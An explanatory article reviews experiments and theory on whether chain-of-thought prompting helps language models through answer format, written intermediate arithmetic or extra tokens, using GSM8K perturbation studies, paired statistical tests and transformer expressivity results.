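# Does chain-of-thought prompting help through its format or its arithmetic? How to test the difference

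## What is being separated, and where a chain can be altered

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These steps are called the chain of thought, or chain. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the method can greatly raise accuracy on arithmetic word problems. PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 17.9% of one standard test set when it answered directly and 56.9% when it wrote a chain first. Small models of that generation gained little or lost accuracy.

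Researchers disagree about why chain-of-thought prompting helps. On the format view, worked examples mainly show the model how to lay out an answer, and the model already has the skill to fill in the content. On the arithmetic view, the gain comes from computing a value, such as 74, in one step and using it in the next. On the extra-token view, any text between the question and the answer gives the network more computation, regardless of its content. More than one of these views could be true. An ordinary chain has a layout, a set of values and a length, and simply comparing answers with and without a chain changes all three at once.

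### How a written step becomes input

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits). The network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. Under greedy decoding, which many of these experiments use, it always picks the most probable token.

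The question and the model's earlier output are part of the same input, so once a model has written "32 + 42 = 74", the 74 is available to every later token. Most experiments on chains test whether later tokens actually depend on earlier steps like this one.

Order matters for the same reason. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to advise on getting a car to a car wash 50 metres away, under a prompt that pushed for the answer first. The model wrote "Walk" and only then reasoned that the car has to get there too. A left-to-right model cannot delete a token it has written, though it can write a correction later.

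Diffusion language models are an exception. They start from a row of blanks and fill in many positions in parallel, so the final answer can become fixed before the reasoning printed above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Answer First, Reason Later*. The printed order of such a model's chain therefore does not show which text could have influenced which.

### Prompts and the usual test

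A direct-answer prompt asks for the final answer with no written steps. A reasoning prompt asks for steps or demonstrates them. Wei and colleagues used demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the new question. Each demonstration in their reasoning prompt had a question, a chain of steps and an answer. For the direct-answer prompt, they left out the chain.

An instruction such as "think step by step" can elicit a chain of thought without any demonstrations, but leaving it out no longer produces a direct answer. Yeom and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, an instruction that only fixed the wording of the last sentence, and 96.4% of the responses still contained reasoning, with a median length of 277 tokens. They had to explicitly forbid steps to get answers of about four tokens. Accuracy was 45.7% with steps forbidden and 77.7% under the looser instruction.

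That comparison, like most of this literature, uses math problems from GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced this set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with solutions that the problem writers wrote in ordinary language. The test set has 1,319 problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the answer.

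GSM8K suits the question because each answer is a single number, which a script can score and a model is unlikely to guess by luck. The steps also contain explicit arithmetic, so an experimenter can change one value and work out exactly which wrong answer should follow.

### One problem, altered four ways

Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations, one of which uses this problem: Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. If they eat 35, how many are left? The chain has two steps, 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. A chain like this usually ends with an answer line, here "The answer is 39". Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) used the same problem in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* to illustrate their alterations.

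| Version | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 32 + 42 = 74 | 74 − 35 = 39 |
| Format perturbation | thirty-two plus forty-two is seventy-four | seventy-four minus thirty-five is thirty-nine |
| Calculation error | 32 + 42 = 76 | 76 − 35 = 41 |
| Copying error | 32 + 47 = 79 | 79 − 35 = 44 |
| Plan error | 42 − 32 = 10 | no fixed continuation |

The format perturbation changes only the scaffold, which is the chain's visible form (layout, wording, order and number of steps) apart from its values. Every value and inference stays correct. The perturbation doesn't isolate the scaffold perfectly, because writing "seventy-four" instead of "74" may add tokens, which could matter on the extra-token view.

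The other three versions contain different kinds of error. A reader can see that 32 + 42 = 76 is false without looking at the question. The equation 32 + 47 = 79 is true, but the reader has to check the question to learn that the sister had 42 chocolates, not 47. In the plan error, 42 − 32 = 10 is true and uses the right numbers, but it gives the difference between the sister's chocolates and Leah's instead of the total. A model that catches one of these errors may miss the others.

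The errors also lead to different answers. If the model carries the altered step forward, which is called error propagation, it should end at 41 after the calculation error and at 44 after the copying error. If it still ends at 39 without using or mentioning the altered step, that is called a bypass. For the plan error, there is no particular number to expect. Wang and colleagues continued their plan error with 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, adding an unexplained 6 so that the nonsensical chain would still end at the right answer.

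Pooling the four as "corrupted steps" discards this information and averages together accuracy losses that can differ enormously. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on GSM8K chains with several kinds of alteration. Wrong equations lowered small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%, while redundant extra sentences lowered accuracy by 0 to 6%.

The labels for these alterations also need care. One of their alterations changes units partway through, so that 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds. The value is still correct, but the number is new and the model must do an extra conversion, so this changes more than the format. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used a procedure that swaps operators, adds one to numbers and exchanges "plus" for "minus". Applied to Leah's first step, those rules could produce 33 + 42 = 74 or 32 − 42 = 74. A drop in accuracy after such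 a mixture shows that damage to the step matters, but not which kind of damage caused the drop.

Models also make these mistakes on their own. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains from LaMDA 137B, another Google model. 8% were correct apart from the calculation, and these are the only ones a calculator would repair. Another 16% were correct apart from a wrong number in an equation, 22% lacked one step, and the rest had larger faults of understanding or coherence.

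### Three places to make the change

An experimenter can put the same false sum, 32 + 42 = 76, in a demonstration, in a chain the model is still writing, or in a finished chain the model only reads. These are different experiments, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from treating them as one.

Suppose the 76 goes into a demonstration. The model then gets a new question, perhaps about cookies, and writes its own chain from scratch. The cookie problem doesn't use Leah's total, so the false sum can't propagate through its arithmetic. The experiment measures how much the model takes from its examples and whether that includes correctness. Wang and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in all the demonstrations so that it was invalid, and the model, an OpenAI system called text-davinci-002, still mostly wrote sensible chains for new questions. A model could learn only layout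 from the demonstrations and still rely completely on the numbers it then computes for itself, so this result doesn't show that the numbers in a chain are unimportant.

To test that reliance, the experimenter has to alter the chain for the question at hand. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave each model a GSM8K question with the first few steps of a solution, altered something in those steps, and let the model write the rest. They ran the same question with the unaltered steps for comparison. In the Leah example, the model would receive "32 + 42 = 76" and have to continue. It might subtract 35 from 76, point out the mistake, or go back to the question and arrive at 39 as if the step were absent. This comes closest to testing the arithmetic view directly, because the model still has work to do and would normally use the altered value to do it. However, the experimenter supplies the opening steps,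 and their style may differ from what the model would have written.

A model given a finished chain receives the question, all the steps and usually the answer line, so it has almost nothing left to compute. If the chain contains 76 but closes with "The answer is 39", a model can score a point by copying the last number. If accuracy falls after a change near the end, that may be because the experimenter changed the number the model was going to copy. Garcia separates generation time, when the model writes the chain, from consumption time, when it reads one. In his experiments, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early while the models were writing, yet the smaller models tended to follow the stated answer when they read a completed chain. Evidence about how models read chains therefore cannot replace evidence about how they write them.

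Any experiment with a supplied chain also needs the question-only accuracy, which is the model's score when it gets the question and no chain. Garcia measured 6% for one small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on the question alone and 97% with a correct chain, so the chain clearly helped. If the model had scored 95% without a chain, an alteration that didn't lower accuracy would have shown very little, since the model could have ignored the chain. This is a real concern with GSM8K, which has been public since 2021 and may be in the training data of recent models.

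### Comparing the same questions

Word problems vary a great deal in difficulty, so if one prompt gets easier problems than another, its score rises for reasons unrelated to the prompt. A paired comparison avoids this problem because the model answers the same questions under both conditions, and the experimenter compares the results question by question.

Most questions then drop out. If the model is right both times, or wrong both times, that question does not favour either condition. The informative ones are the discordant items, which the model answers correctly under one condition and wrongly under the other. Wang and colleagues reported enough to reconstruct the whole table for their 800 GSM8K questions, with correct demonstrations on one side and invalid ones on the other:

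| | Right after invalid demonstrations | Wrong after invalid demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Right after correct demonstrations | 254 | 134 |
| Wrong after correct demonstrations | 62 | 350 |

Accuracy was 48.5% with correct demonstrations and 39.5% with invalid ones, a gap of nine percentage points, or 72 questions. This is the net difference across the 196 questions answered correctly under only one condition, 134 with correct demonstrations and 62 with invalid ones.

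The standard test for this situation is McNemar's test. If the two conditions were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b items on one side and c on the other, b would then follow a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and a probability of one half. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. For 134 against 62, it is below one in a million, so the invalid demonstrations reduced this model's accuracy somewhat, though the model kept most of the gain.

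Smaller counts give less decisive results. Yeom and colleagues compared two instructions, one of which added "Let's think step by step", on 247 questions. Under their ordinary decoding method, the added sentence lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. But the two instructions differed in correctness on only 36 questions, with 24 correct only without the sentence and 12 correct only with it. The test gives p = 0.065, so the drop could plausibly be due to chance.

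The model got 62 questions right only after invalid demonstrations, against the overall trend, and Wang and colleagues took these as further evidence that validity matters little. Some of these reversals probably came only from the change of wording. Yeom and colleagues compared two error-free instructions that both led the model to write chains, and the results still differed on 36 of 247 questions. Before interpreting individual reversals, an experimenter should find out how many answers flip when the prompt changes in some harmless way.

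## The view that examples mainly teach a format

The format view holds that the worked examples in a prompt supply only the layout of the answer. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of arithmetic, and eight worked word problems can't add much to that.

If examples mainly teach a format, a plain instruction to reason should help almost as much as worked examples. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. It solved 30.4% of GSM8K problems when the prompt didn't mention reasoning, 64.1% after "Let's think step by step", which contains no arithmetic, and 64.7% with eight solved problems written by Wei and colleagues. Repeated runs differed by a point or more, so the last two scores are effectively equal.

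On this view, a model should also be able to use skills that its examples never show. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) gave models examples solved using only addition, or only multiplication, and tested them on problems that needed both. The OpenAI model text-davinci-002 solved 50.3% after the addition examples, 50.1% after the multiplication examples and 52.0% after a mixture. Since it solved half of the problems without seeing multiplication in its examples, it must have learned to multiply in training. Ye and colleagues instead emphasise the small advantage of the mixture, which they take as a sign that models combine what different examples show.

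The format view also predicts that mistakes in the examples should reduce accuracy only slightly, as long as the examples still look like solutions. Most of the research has tested this prediction, and the results are much less consistent.

### Demonstrations with a senseless plan

Wang and colleagues got the idea from earlier studies of classification, in which replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones did little harm on some tasks. For arithmetic, they separated the numbers and equations in each chain from the wording around them. They then damaged the demonstrations in seven ways. One was the invalid reasoning already described, in which they kept the opening facts and rewrote the rest by hand. In the other six, they either put parts of the chain in the wrong places or replaced them with material unrelated to the question.

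The table gives the results for text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions. The third column is the share of the gain that remained, calculated as (accuracy − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4). The last column is the share of the intermediate values in GSM8K's own solutions that the model also wrote in its chains.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Gain kept | Intermediate values found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no chain | 15.4% | – | – |
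| Valid chains | 48.5% | 100% | 43.9% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 73% | 39.8% |
| Numbers and equations in the wrong places | 35.8% | 62% | 35.3% |
| Wording from another problem | 32.8% | 53% | 29.5% |
| Numbers that are not in the question | 27.5% | 37% | 21.4% |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 25.8% | 31% | 24.1% |
| Both parts in the wrong order | 23.1% | 23% | 25.2% |
| Both parts unrelated to the question | 11.0% | below zero | 9.6% |

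Wang and colleagues report that with invalid reasoning in the demonstrations, the model reached over 80 to 90% of its normal chain-of-thought performance. The ratios are 81% for answer accuracy (39.5 / 48.5) and 91% for the intermediate values (39.8 / 43.9). The accuracy ratio overstates the benefit of the invalid demonstrations because it includes the 15.4% of problems that the model solves without any chain. Demonstrations with no benefit at all would still reach 32% of normal performance. Invalid demonstrations kept 73% of the gain that normal chain-of-thought demonstrations gave over direct answering.

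The loss of the other 27% is real, since the 95% interval around the nine-point drop runs from roughly 6 to 12 points. The drop was about the same for short and long problems. If models were learning how to plan from the examples, one might expect bad examples to do more damage on longer problems.

The wrong-order rows contain some of the best evidence for the format view. Shuffling the sentences lowered the score by 22.7 points, more than twice as much as replacing the reasoning with nonsense. Order is part of the format, so the model was apparently more sensitive to the format of the examples than to whether they made sense. The comparison is imperfect because shuffling can also make a sentence false. Leah's shuffled chain, for example, opens with the false statement "After eating 32, they had 42 pieces left in total".

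### True sums and false sums

The prompt with invalid demonstrations has 19 equations across its eight examples, and all of them are correct. In one example, Jason starts with 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The chain adds 20 and 12 to get 32, introduces the unsupported statement that Jason has four times as many as Denny, and divides by four to get 8, which is the right answer. Seven of the eight final answers are right. The exception is a problem about golf balls, where the chain gives 37 instead of 33.

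The examples therefore had correct arithmetic, mostly correct answers and absurd plans. The model's score shows that it tolerates errors in the examples' plans, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it also tolerates calculation errors.

The condition with numbers that are not in the question is closer to a test of the values. For example, Leah has 19 chocolates instead of 32, her sister has 31 instead of 42, and the chain correctly computes 19 + 31 = 50 and 50 − 29 = 21. These copying errors lowered performance by 21 points. The model apparently learned from the examples that the numbers in a chain needn't come from the question. Its chains used fewer than 60% of the numbers in the new questions, compared with about 80% in most other conditions.

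A defender of the format view could answer that "use the numbers in the question" is itself a rule of format. Wang and colleagues argue roughly this, concluding that the demonstrations specify an output format whose steps are relevant to the question and in a sensible order. This position is reasonable, but it stretches the meaning of "format". A chain about 19 and 31 chocolates has exactly the same scaffold as one about 32 and 42, and a reader needs the question to tell which is right. If format includes getting the values right, the format view no longer differs much from its rivals.

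All eight answer lines in that condition were also wrong for their questions, because the chains started from the wrong numbers. Some of the 21-point loss may come from the wrong answers rather than the unfamiliar numbers.

### Models that need the examples less

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more models, including Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with extra training that included chains of thought for arithmetic problems.

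| Model | No chain | Valid chains | Invalid reasoning | Both parts unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 16.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The Flan-PaLM row fits the format view almost perfectly. In the last column, the prompt pairs a question about Leah's chocolates with a chain about how long Patricia wants her hair to be, whose numbers appear nowhere in the question. Flan-PaLM still scored as well as it did with valid chains, and its scores under all seven kinds of damage lay between 63.9% and 65.8%. Any chain was enough to make it write out steps instead of answering directly.

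Its result also shows that these tests are uninformative for a model that doesn't need the demonstrations, because damaging them can't lower its accuracy much. GPT-3.5-turbo is probably another such model. Jin and colleagues changed the questions and numbers in its demonstrations until they no longer made sense. In one, Wendy uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them in one album, while the chain of thought has 54 pictures, with 27 in an album and 12 left over. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 64.7% to 62.1%, but the model scored 64.1% with no demonstrations at all, so the intact ones had added only 0.6 percentage points.

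These models are now several generations old. LLaDA-8B relies even less on demonstrations, since it nearly always writes out its reasoning without any. The format view of demonstrations may be correct for such a model but explain little, because the model already learned to write a chain in training.

### What happens when the sums are wrong

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) put false sums in the demonstrations they gave PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM. The model solved 10.11% of GSM8K problems directly and 27.37% with valid reasoning chains in the examples. With false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 in the examples, it solved 24.39%, keeping 83% of the gain. Rewriting the sentences in the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character ("With 5 toys, Shawn started"), lowered accuracy slightly more, to 23.22%.

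Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also replaced the numbers with Greek letters, so that a chain ended in α + λ = π, and the model still solved 25.70% of the problems. Question by question, its results agreed moderately to substantially with its results after ordinary chains, and very little with its direct answers, so the letters hadn't simply led it to solve a different set of problems. But this condition and a similar one with decimals are weaker evidence than they appear, because the questions were changed to match the chains. A demonstration with 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 is therefore correct. Wang and colleagues made the same criticism.

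Two of the other conditions fit the format view less well. The sentences without the equations gave 21.46% accuracy. A single equation without sentences gave 10.01%, no better than a direct answer. The equation in their example was 5 + (2 × 2) = 9, which never writes the intermediate 4 as a separate value. When Ye and colleagues removed the sentences but kept every step, as in "32+42=74, 74-35=39", text-davinci-002 solved 45.5% of problems, compared with 26.5% when answering directly. The models were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this difference if writing the intermediate value matters.

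Ye and colleagues obtained very different results with false sums. The table shows three of their models on GSM8K.

| Demonstrations | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no chain | 7.5% | 11.0% | 26.5% |
| Correct chains | 26.0% | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Chains with false values | 17.0% | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Result of the first sum left blank | 21.0% | 12.5% | 29.5% |
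| Both equations left blank | 16.0% | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Chain taken from another example | 3.0% | 1.0% | 34.5% |

With false values, text-davinci-002 did ten points worse than with no chain at all, though the same model kept 73% of its gain with the senseless plans of Wang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also used the Leah problem, but their version has 32 + 42 = 62, then 62 − 35 = 27, then "The answer is 27". The false sum makes the answer line wrong too, so the table can't separate the effect of false sums from the effect of wrong answers.

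The blanks avoid that problem. They removed only the values and kept the wording, the order of the steps and the correct final answer. Text-davinci-002 lost nearly the entire gain, falling from 57.5% to 29.5% or 27.5%. This is hard to explain if the examples teach only a format, since most of the format was still there. The model may have copied the gaps and left out values that it needed. Or the gaps may have made the examples look like damaged text, and the model produced more of the same. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

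False values barely lowered accuracy on an easier task. Ye and colleagues asked the models to join the last letters of two words, and gave examples in which the last letter of "Bill" was listed as y. Text-davinci-002 scored 99.5% after these examples, 100% after correct ones and 16% with no chain of thought. The layout evidently conveyed the task despite the false letters. Wrong content greatly lowered the same model's accuracy on the harder task, and the difference in difficulty may be part of the reason.

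The gap between the two GSM8K results with false sums is harder to explain. PaLM-62B kept 83% of its gain, davinci kept about half, and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 kept none. The text-davinci models, unlike davinci, had extra training to follow instructions, so they may have imitated the examples more closely, including the errors. Checking this guess would require counting the false sums in the chains the models wrote for new questions.

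Jin and colleagues put one error in each demonstration for GPT-3.5-turbo and described the effect on arithmetic as minimal. They concluded that the model learns the pattern of a chain more than any single computation. This appears to favour format, but the error in the printed example is so mild that a person might take it for a typing mistake. Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the chain contains the equation 10 + 8 = 48. The total is still right, and the next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48.

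### Longer chains and harder tasks

The same study also tested the number of steps, another part of the scaffold. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the demonstrations with steps that added no new facts, such as repeating the question, restating the situation so far, writing an equation or checking the answer. Expanding hand-written examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.7% to 70.1%, and expanding model-generated examples raised it from 65.8% to 78.8%. When GPT-4 instead merged pairs of sentences without removing information, performance fell to about the level of a prompt with no demonstrations. Jin and colleagues concluded that the length of a chain matters more than its accuracy.

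Their experiment doesn't isolate length, because some of the added steps help in other ways even though they add no facts. Checking an answer can catch a mistake, and writing an equation can organise a solution. They also reported results for the best number of steps on each set of problems, which makes the gains look larger than if the number had been fixed beforehand. On SingleEq, a set of simpler problems, the expanded hand-written examples lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%. The extra-token view would also predict an improvement if longer examples led the model to write longer chains.

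Early critics of this research objected that GSM8K and the other tests were too few and too easy. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova et al., 2023) tested invalid demonstrations on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had done especially poorly. The tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to understanding dates. One invalid example simplifies "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. A second mistake of the same kind cancels the first, so the chain still ends at the right answer.

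Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, scored highest on average when its prompt contained valid chains of thought. It scored almost as well with invalid chains, and both beat direct answers, but no type of prompt was best on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the published examples for at least three of the tasks, which they corrected before the comparison. One example read (−61) × (−3) = 123, but the first number should have been −41. Researchers had been using these examples as their standard of valid reasoning, apparently without noticing the mistakes.

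Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one model, and their invalid chains all ended in correct answers. So did nearly all the invalid chains of Wang and colleagues, and the example that Jin and colleagues print for their single-error test. The examples of Ye and colleagues ended in wrong answers and hurt performance much more. A correct answer line may therefore reduce the harm from a flawed example. It can't be the whole explanation, because shuffled sentences and blank equations seriously hurt performance even with the correct answers still in place.

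Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found one task where examples with the usual form but false content misled the model. The model had to judge whether sentences such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" were plausible, which requires knowing that Murray plays basketball and that "from the line" refers to basketball. PaLM-62B scored 71.08% with direct prompting and 93.67% after examples with valid chains of thought. After examples that matched activities with the wrong sports, it scored 46.02%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

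### Training on flawed chains

Training a model on flawed chains is a harsher test than showing them in a prompt, because training changes the model's weights and its effects last beyond the prompt. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compares training on human-written chains with training on chains from larger models. Small models could improve by training on larger models' chains that all ended in wrong answers, and in some cases they did better than with correct human solutions. The experiments covered Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on mathematics, number puzzles and programming.

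*Shape of Thought* offers two explanations. The first is that text from another language model is closer to what the small model would write itself, and so easier to learn from. To test this, the researchers used a model to paraphrase the human solutions, and training on the paraphrases worked better than training on the originals. This is good evidence that style matters, and it fits the format view well.

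The other explanation gives correctness a larger role. A chain with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps, so a small model can learn valid arithmetic from it. This makes a set of chains with no correct final answers very different from a set with no correct sums. The experiments also tested how much error the models could tolerate, using chains with increasing amounts of it.

The results also vary by task. One table seems to use W for chains with wrong answers and G for chains with right ones. If so, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 49% on GSM8K after training on wrong-answer chains, 48% after right-answer chains and 25% after human solutions. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, it averaged 18% after wrong-answer chains and 34% after right-answer ones. Style would then account for most of the gain over human solutions on GSM8K,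 while correctness nearly doubled the score on Countdown.

### What the models wrote for themselves

None of these results show that the arithmetic in a model's own chain has no effect on its answer, because text-davinci-002 still wrote sensible chains after invalid demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found these chains generally indistinguishable from its usual ones. When the answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always valid.

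The mistakes were similar too. Wang and colleagues examined 20 questions that the model answered correctly only after valid demonstrations, and 20 that it answered correctly only after invalid ones. In both groups, 20% of the wrong chains failed because of a calculation error. Most of the others failed because of a misinterpretation of the question or a missing step.

Invalid demonstrations would therefore do equally little harm whether a model needs to write 74 before it can subtract 35 or would reach the same answer without writing it.

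The last column of the first table is consistent with the arithmetic view. Across the eight kinds of demonstration with chains, text-davinci-002's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with its share of correct intermediate values. This doesn't prove that the values produced the answers, because a model that misunderstands a problem will get both wrong. In one condition, where the demonstrations used numbers from outside the question, text-davinci-003's share of correct intermediate values fell from 48.4% to 32.5%, but its accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 47.2%. The model may have reached some answers by a different route, or without writing down all of the values.

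Valid steps next to a right answer don't prove that the model used those steps, either. *Beyond Semantics* describes models trained on traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, where a program can check every step. Models trained on the traces produced much better solutions than models trained on solutions alone. Yet even when the training traces were entirely correct, the models still produced invalid traces while arriving at correct solutions.

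## The view that written intermediate results produce the gain

If the arithmetic view is right, the gain should disappear when the model doesn't write values such as Leah's 74, or writes them only after the answer, even if the rest of the chain stays. The gain should also be largest on problems with intermediate values to write.

### Leaving out the values

Wei and colleagues tried three substitutes for the ordinary chain in their demonstrations: a single equation before the answer, a row of dots with one dot for each character in that equation, and the full chain moved to after the answer. The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy in percent. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are sets of word problems that mostly need fewer steps than those in GSM8K. The last two columns show tasks without arithmetic: joining the last letters of two words, and tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people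 flip it or leave it alone.

| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Chain, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| One equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then chain | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

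The dots test whether the model only needs more tokens before it answers. They didn't raise this model's accuracy on any of the word problems. But a row of dots as long as an equation is much shorter than a chain of thought, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a longer row.

Placing the chain after the answer tests whether worked solutions help by helping the model access relevant knowledge. The demonstrations keep the same wording, values and length, but the model gives its answer before writing its own steps. The gain disappeared on GSM8K, and on the letter task accuracy fell from 77.5% to zero. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because only the order changes. The most obvious reason for order to matter is that an answer can't depend on steps that come after it, although a defender of the format view can still count order as part of the format.

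The single equation is harder to interpret. It kept 78% of the gain on SVAMP and 89% on ASDiv, but none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues conclude that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation without first reasoning about them in sentences. Their example asks for Mike's total ping pong score when he scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. The equation does misrepresent the question, since 20 is a number of minutes. But the expression equals 9, the correct total, so LaMDA also made an arithmetic error. With an ordinary chain, it wrote 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then reached 9.

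The equation-only prompt removes both the sentences and the intermediate values, so its results can't show which loss lowered LaMDA's accuracy. In the same study, one researcher rewrote the chains in a terse style, such as "5*4 = 20 new computers were added", which cut words but kept every intermediate value. Accuracy on GSM8K was 11.1%, about twice the equation-only score, and on the three easier sets the terse chains did slightly better than the ordinary ones. Ye and colleagues' equations, such as "32+42=74, 74-35=39", also kept most of the gain without any sentences. These results suggest that the missing values caused much of the drop in accuracy, though the sentences evidently also helped LaMDA on the harder questions.

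### One operation or several

Problems in the SingleOp subset of MAWPS need one operation, while those in the MultiArith subset need more than one. A one-operation problem has no intermediate result to write. A chain of thought for it still has a format and adds tokens before the answer, so it could help if the gain comes from either of those.

| Model | SingleOp, direct | SingleOp, chain | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, chain |
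|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2% | 76.2% | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| text-davinci-002 | 90.9% | 88.8% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
| Codex | 93.1% | 91.8% | 44.0% | 96.2% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1% | 94.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled every model's accuracy on MultiArith but barely changed it on SingleOp. Three of the models had little room to improve on SingleOp, but LaMDA got more than a quarter of those problems wrong without it and still gained only three percentage points.

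This fits the arithmetic view well but doesn't prove it. Problems with more operations also require more planning, and a chain could help a model decide what to compute next even if the numbers in it were useless.

### Why writing a number could help

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written values to matter. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes the internal state at a position in the text using only the previous layer's states at that position and earlier ones. A transformer with d layers can therefore perform at most d sequential stages of calculation from the question to the next token, however long the question is.

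To answer Leah's question without writing intermediate steps, the network has to represent 74 in some middle layer so that the layers above it can subtract 35. If 74 emerges only in the top layer, no layer is left to do the subtraction. When the network writes the number, the software turns the top layer's output into the token "74" and feeds it back in at the bottom, so all d layers can use it. After t written tokens, a calculation can have up to (t + 1)d sequential stages.

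A fixed token such as a dot doesn't have this effect. The network computes new states at the dot's position, and later positions can read them, so dots do allow more parallel computation. But the first layer receives the same dot whether the top layer had arrived at 74 or 76. Information from the question therefore still passes up through the layers only once before the answer, and the limit stays at d. If the model chooses how many dots to write, the count could carry a little information, but Wei and colleagues' dots didn't encode a running total.

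The written 74 doesn't tell the network anything new, since 32 and 42 already determine it. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, propose a measure that illustrates this point. If Y is the correct final answer and X_j is the state of the solution after step j, they define the information gain of that step as

E[log p(Y | X_j)] − E[log p(Y | X_{j−1})].

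The gain is how much more confidently a reader can predict the right answer after seeing the step. They estimate it by training a separate model to predict Y from partial chains, and use it to locate faulty steps. For a reader that could do any calculation instantly, the gain from 74 would be zero. A positive gain means the step contains work the reader couldn't easily do for itself. The measure doesn't show that the model that wrote the chain used the step, because a different model does the reading.

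### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the input length, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel computations |
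| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve as the input grows, provided the circuits don't become too large. A finite-state machine is a simple device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a single state, much like someone tracking the coin in the coin-flip task. Merrill and Sabharwal's Theorem 2 covers longer calculations. It shows that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing t tokens. They summarise the general result as

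TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

By writing t(n) tokens, transformers can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps, but no problem that requires more than roughly t(n) + log n cells of memory.

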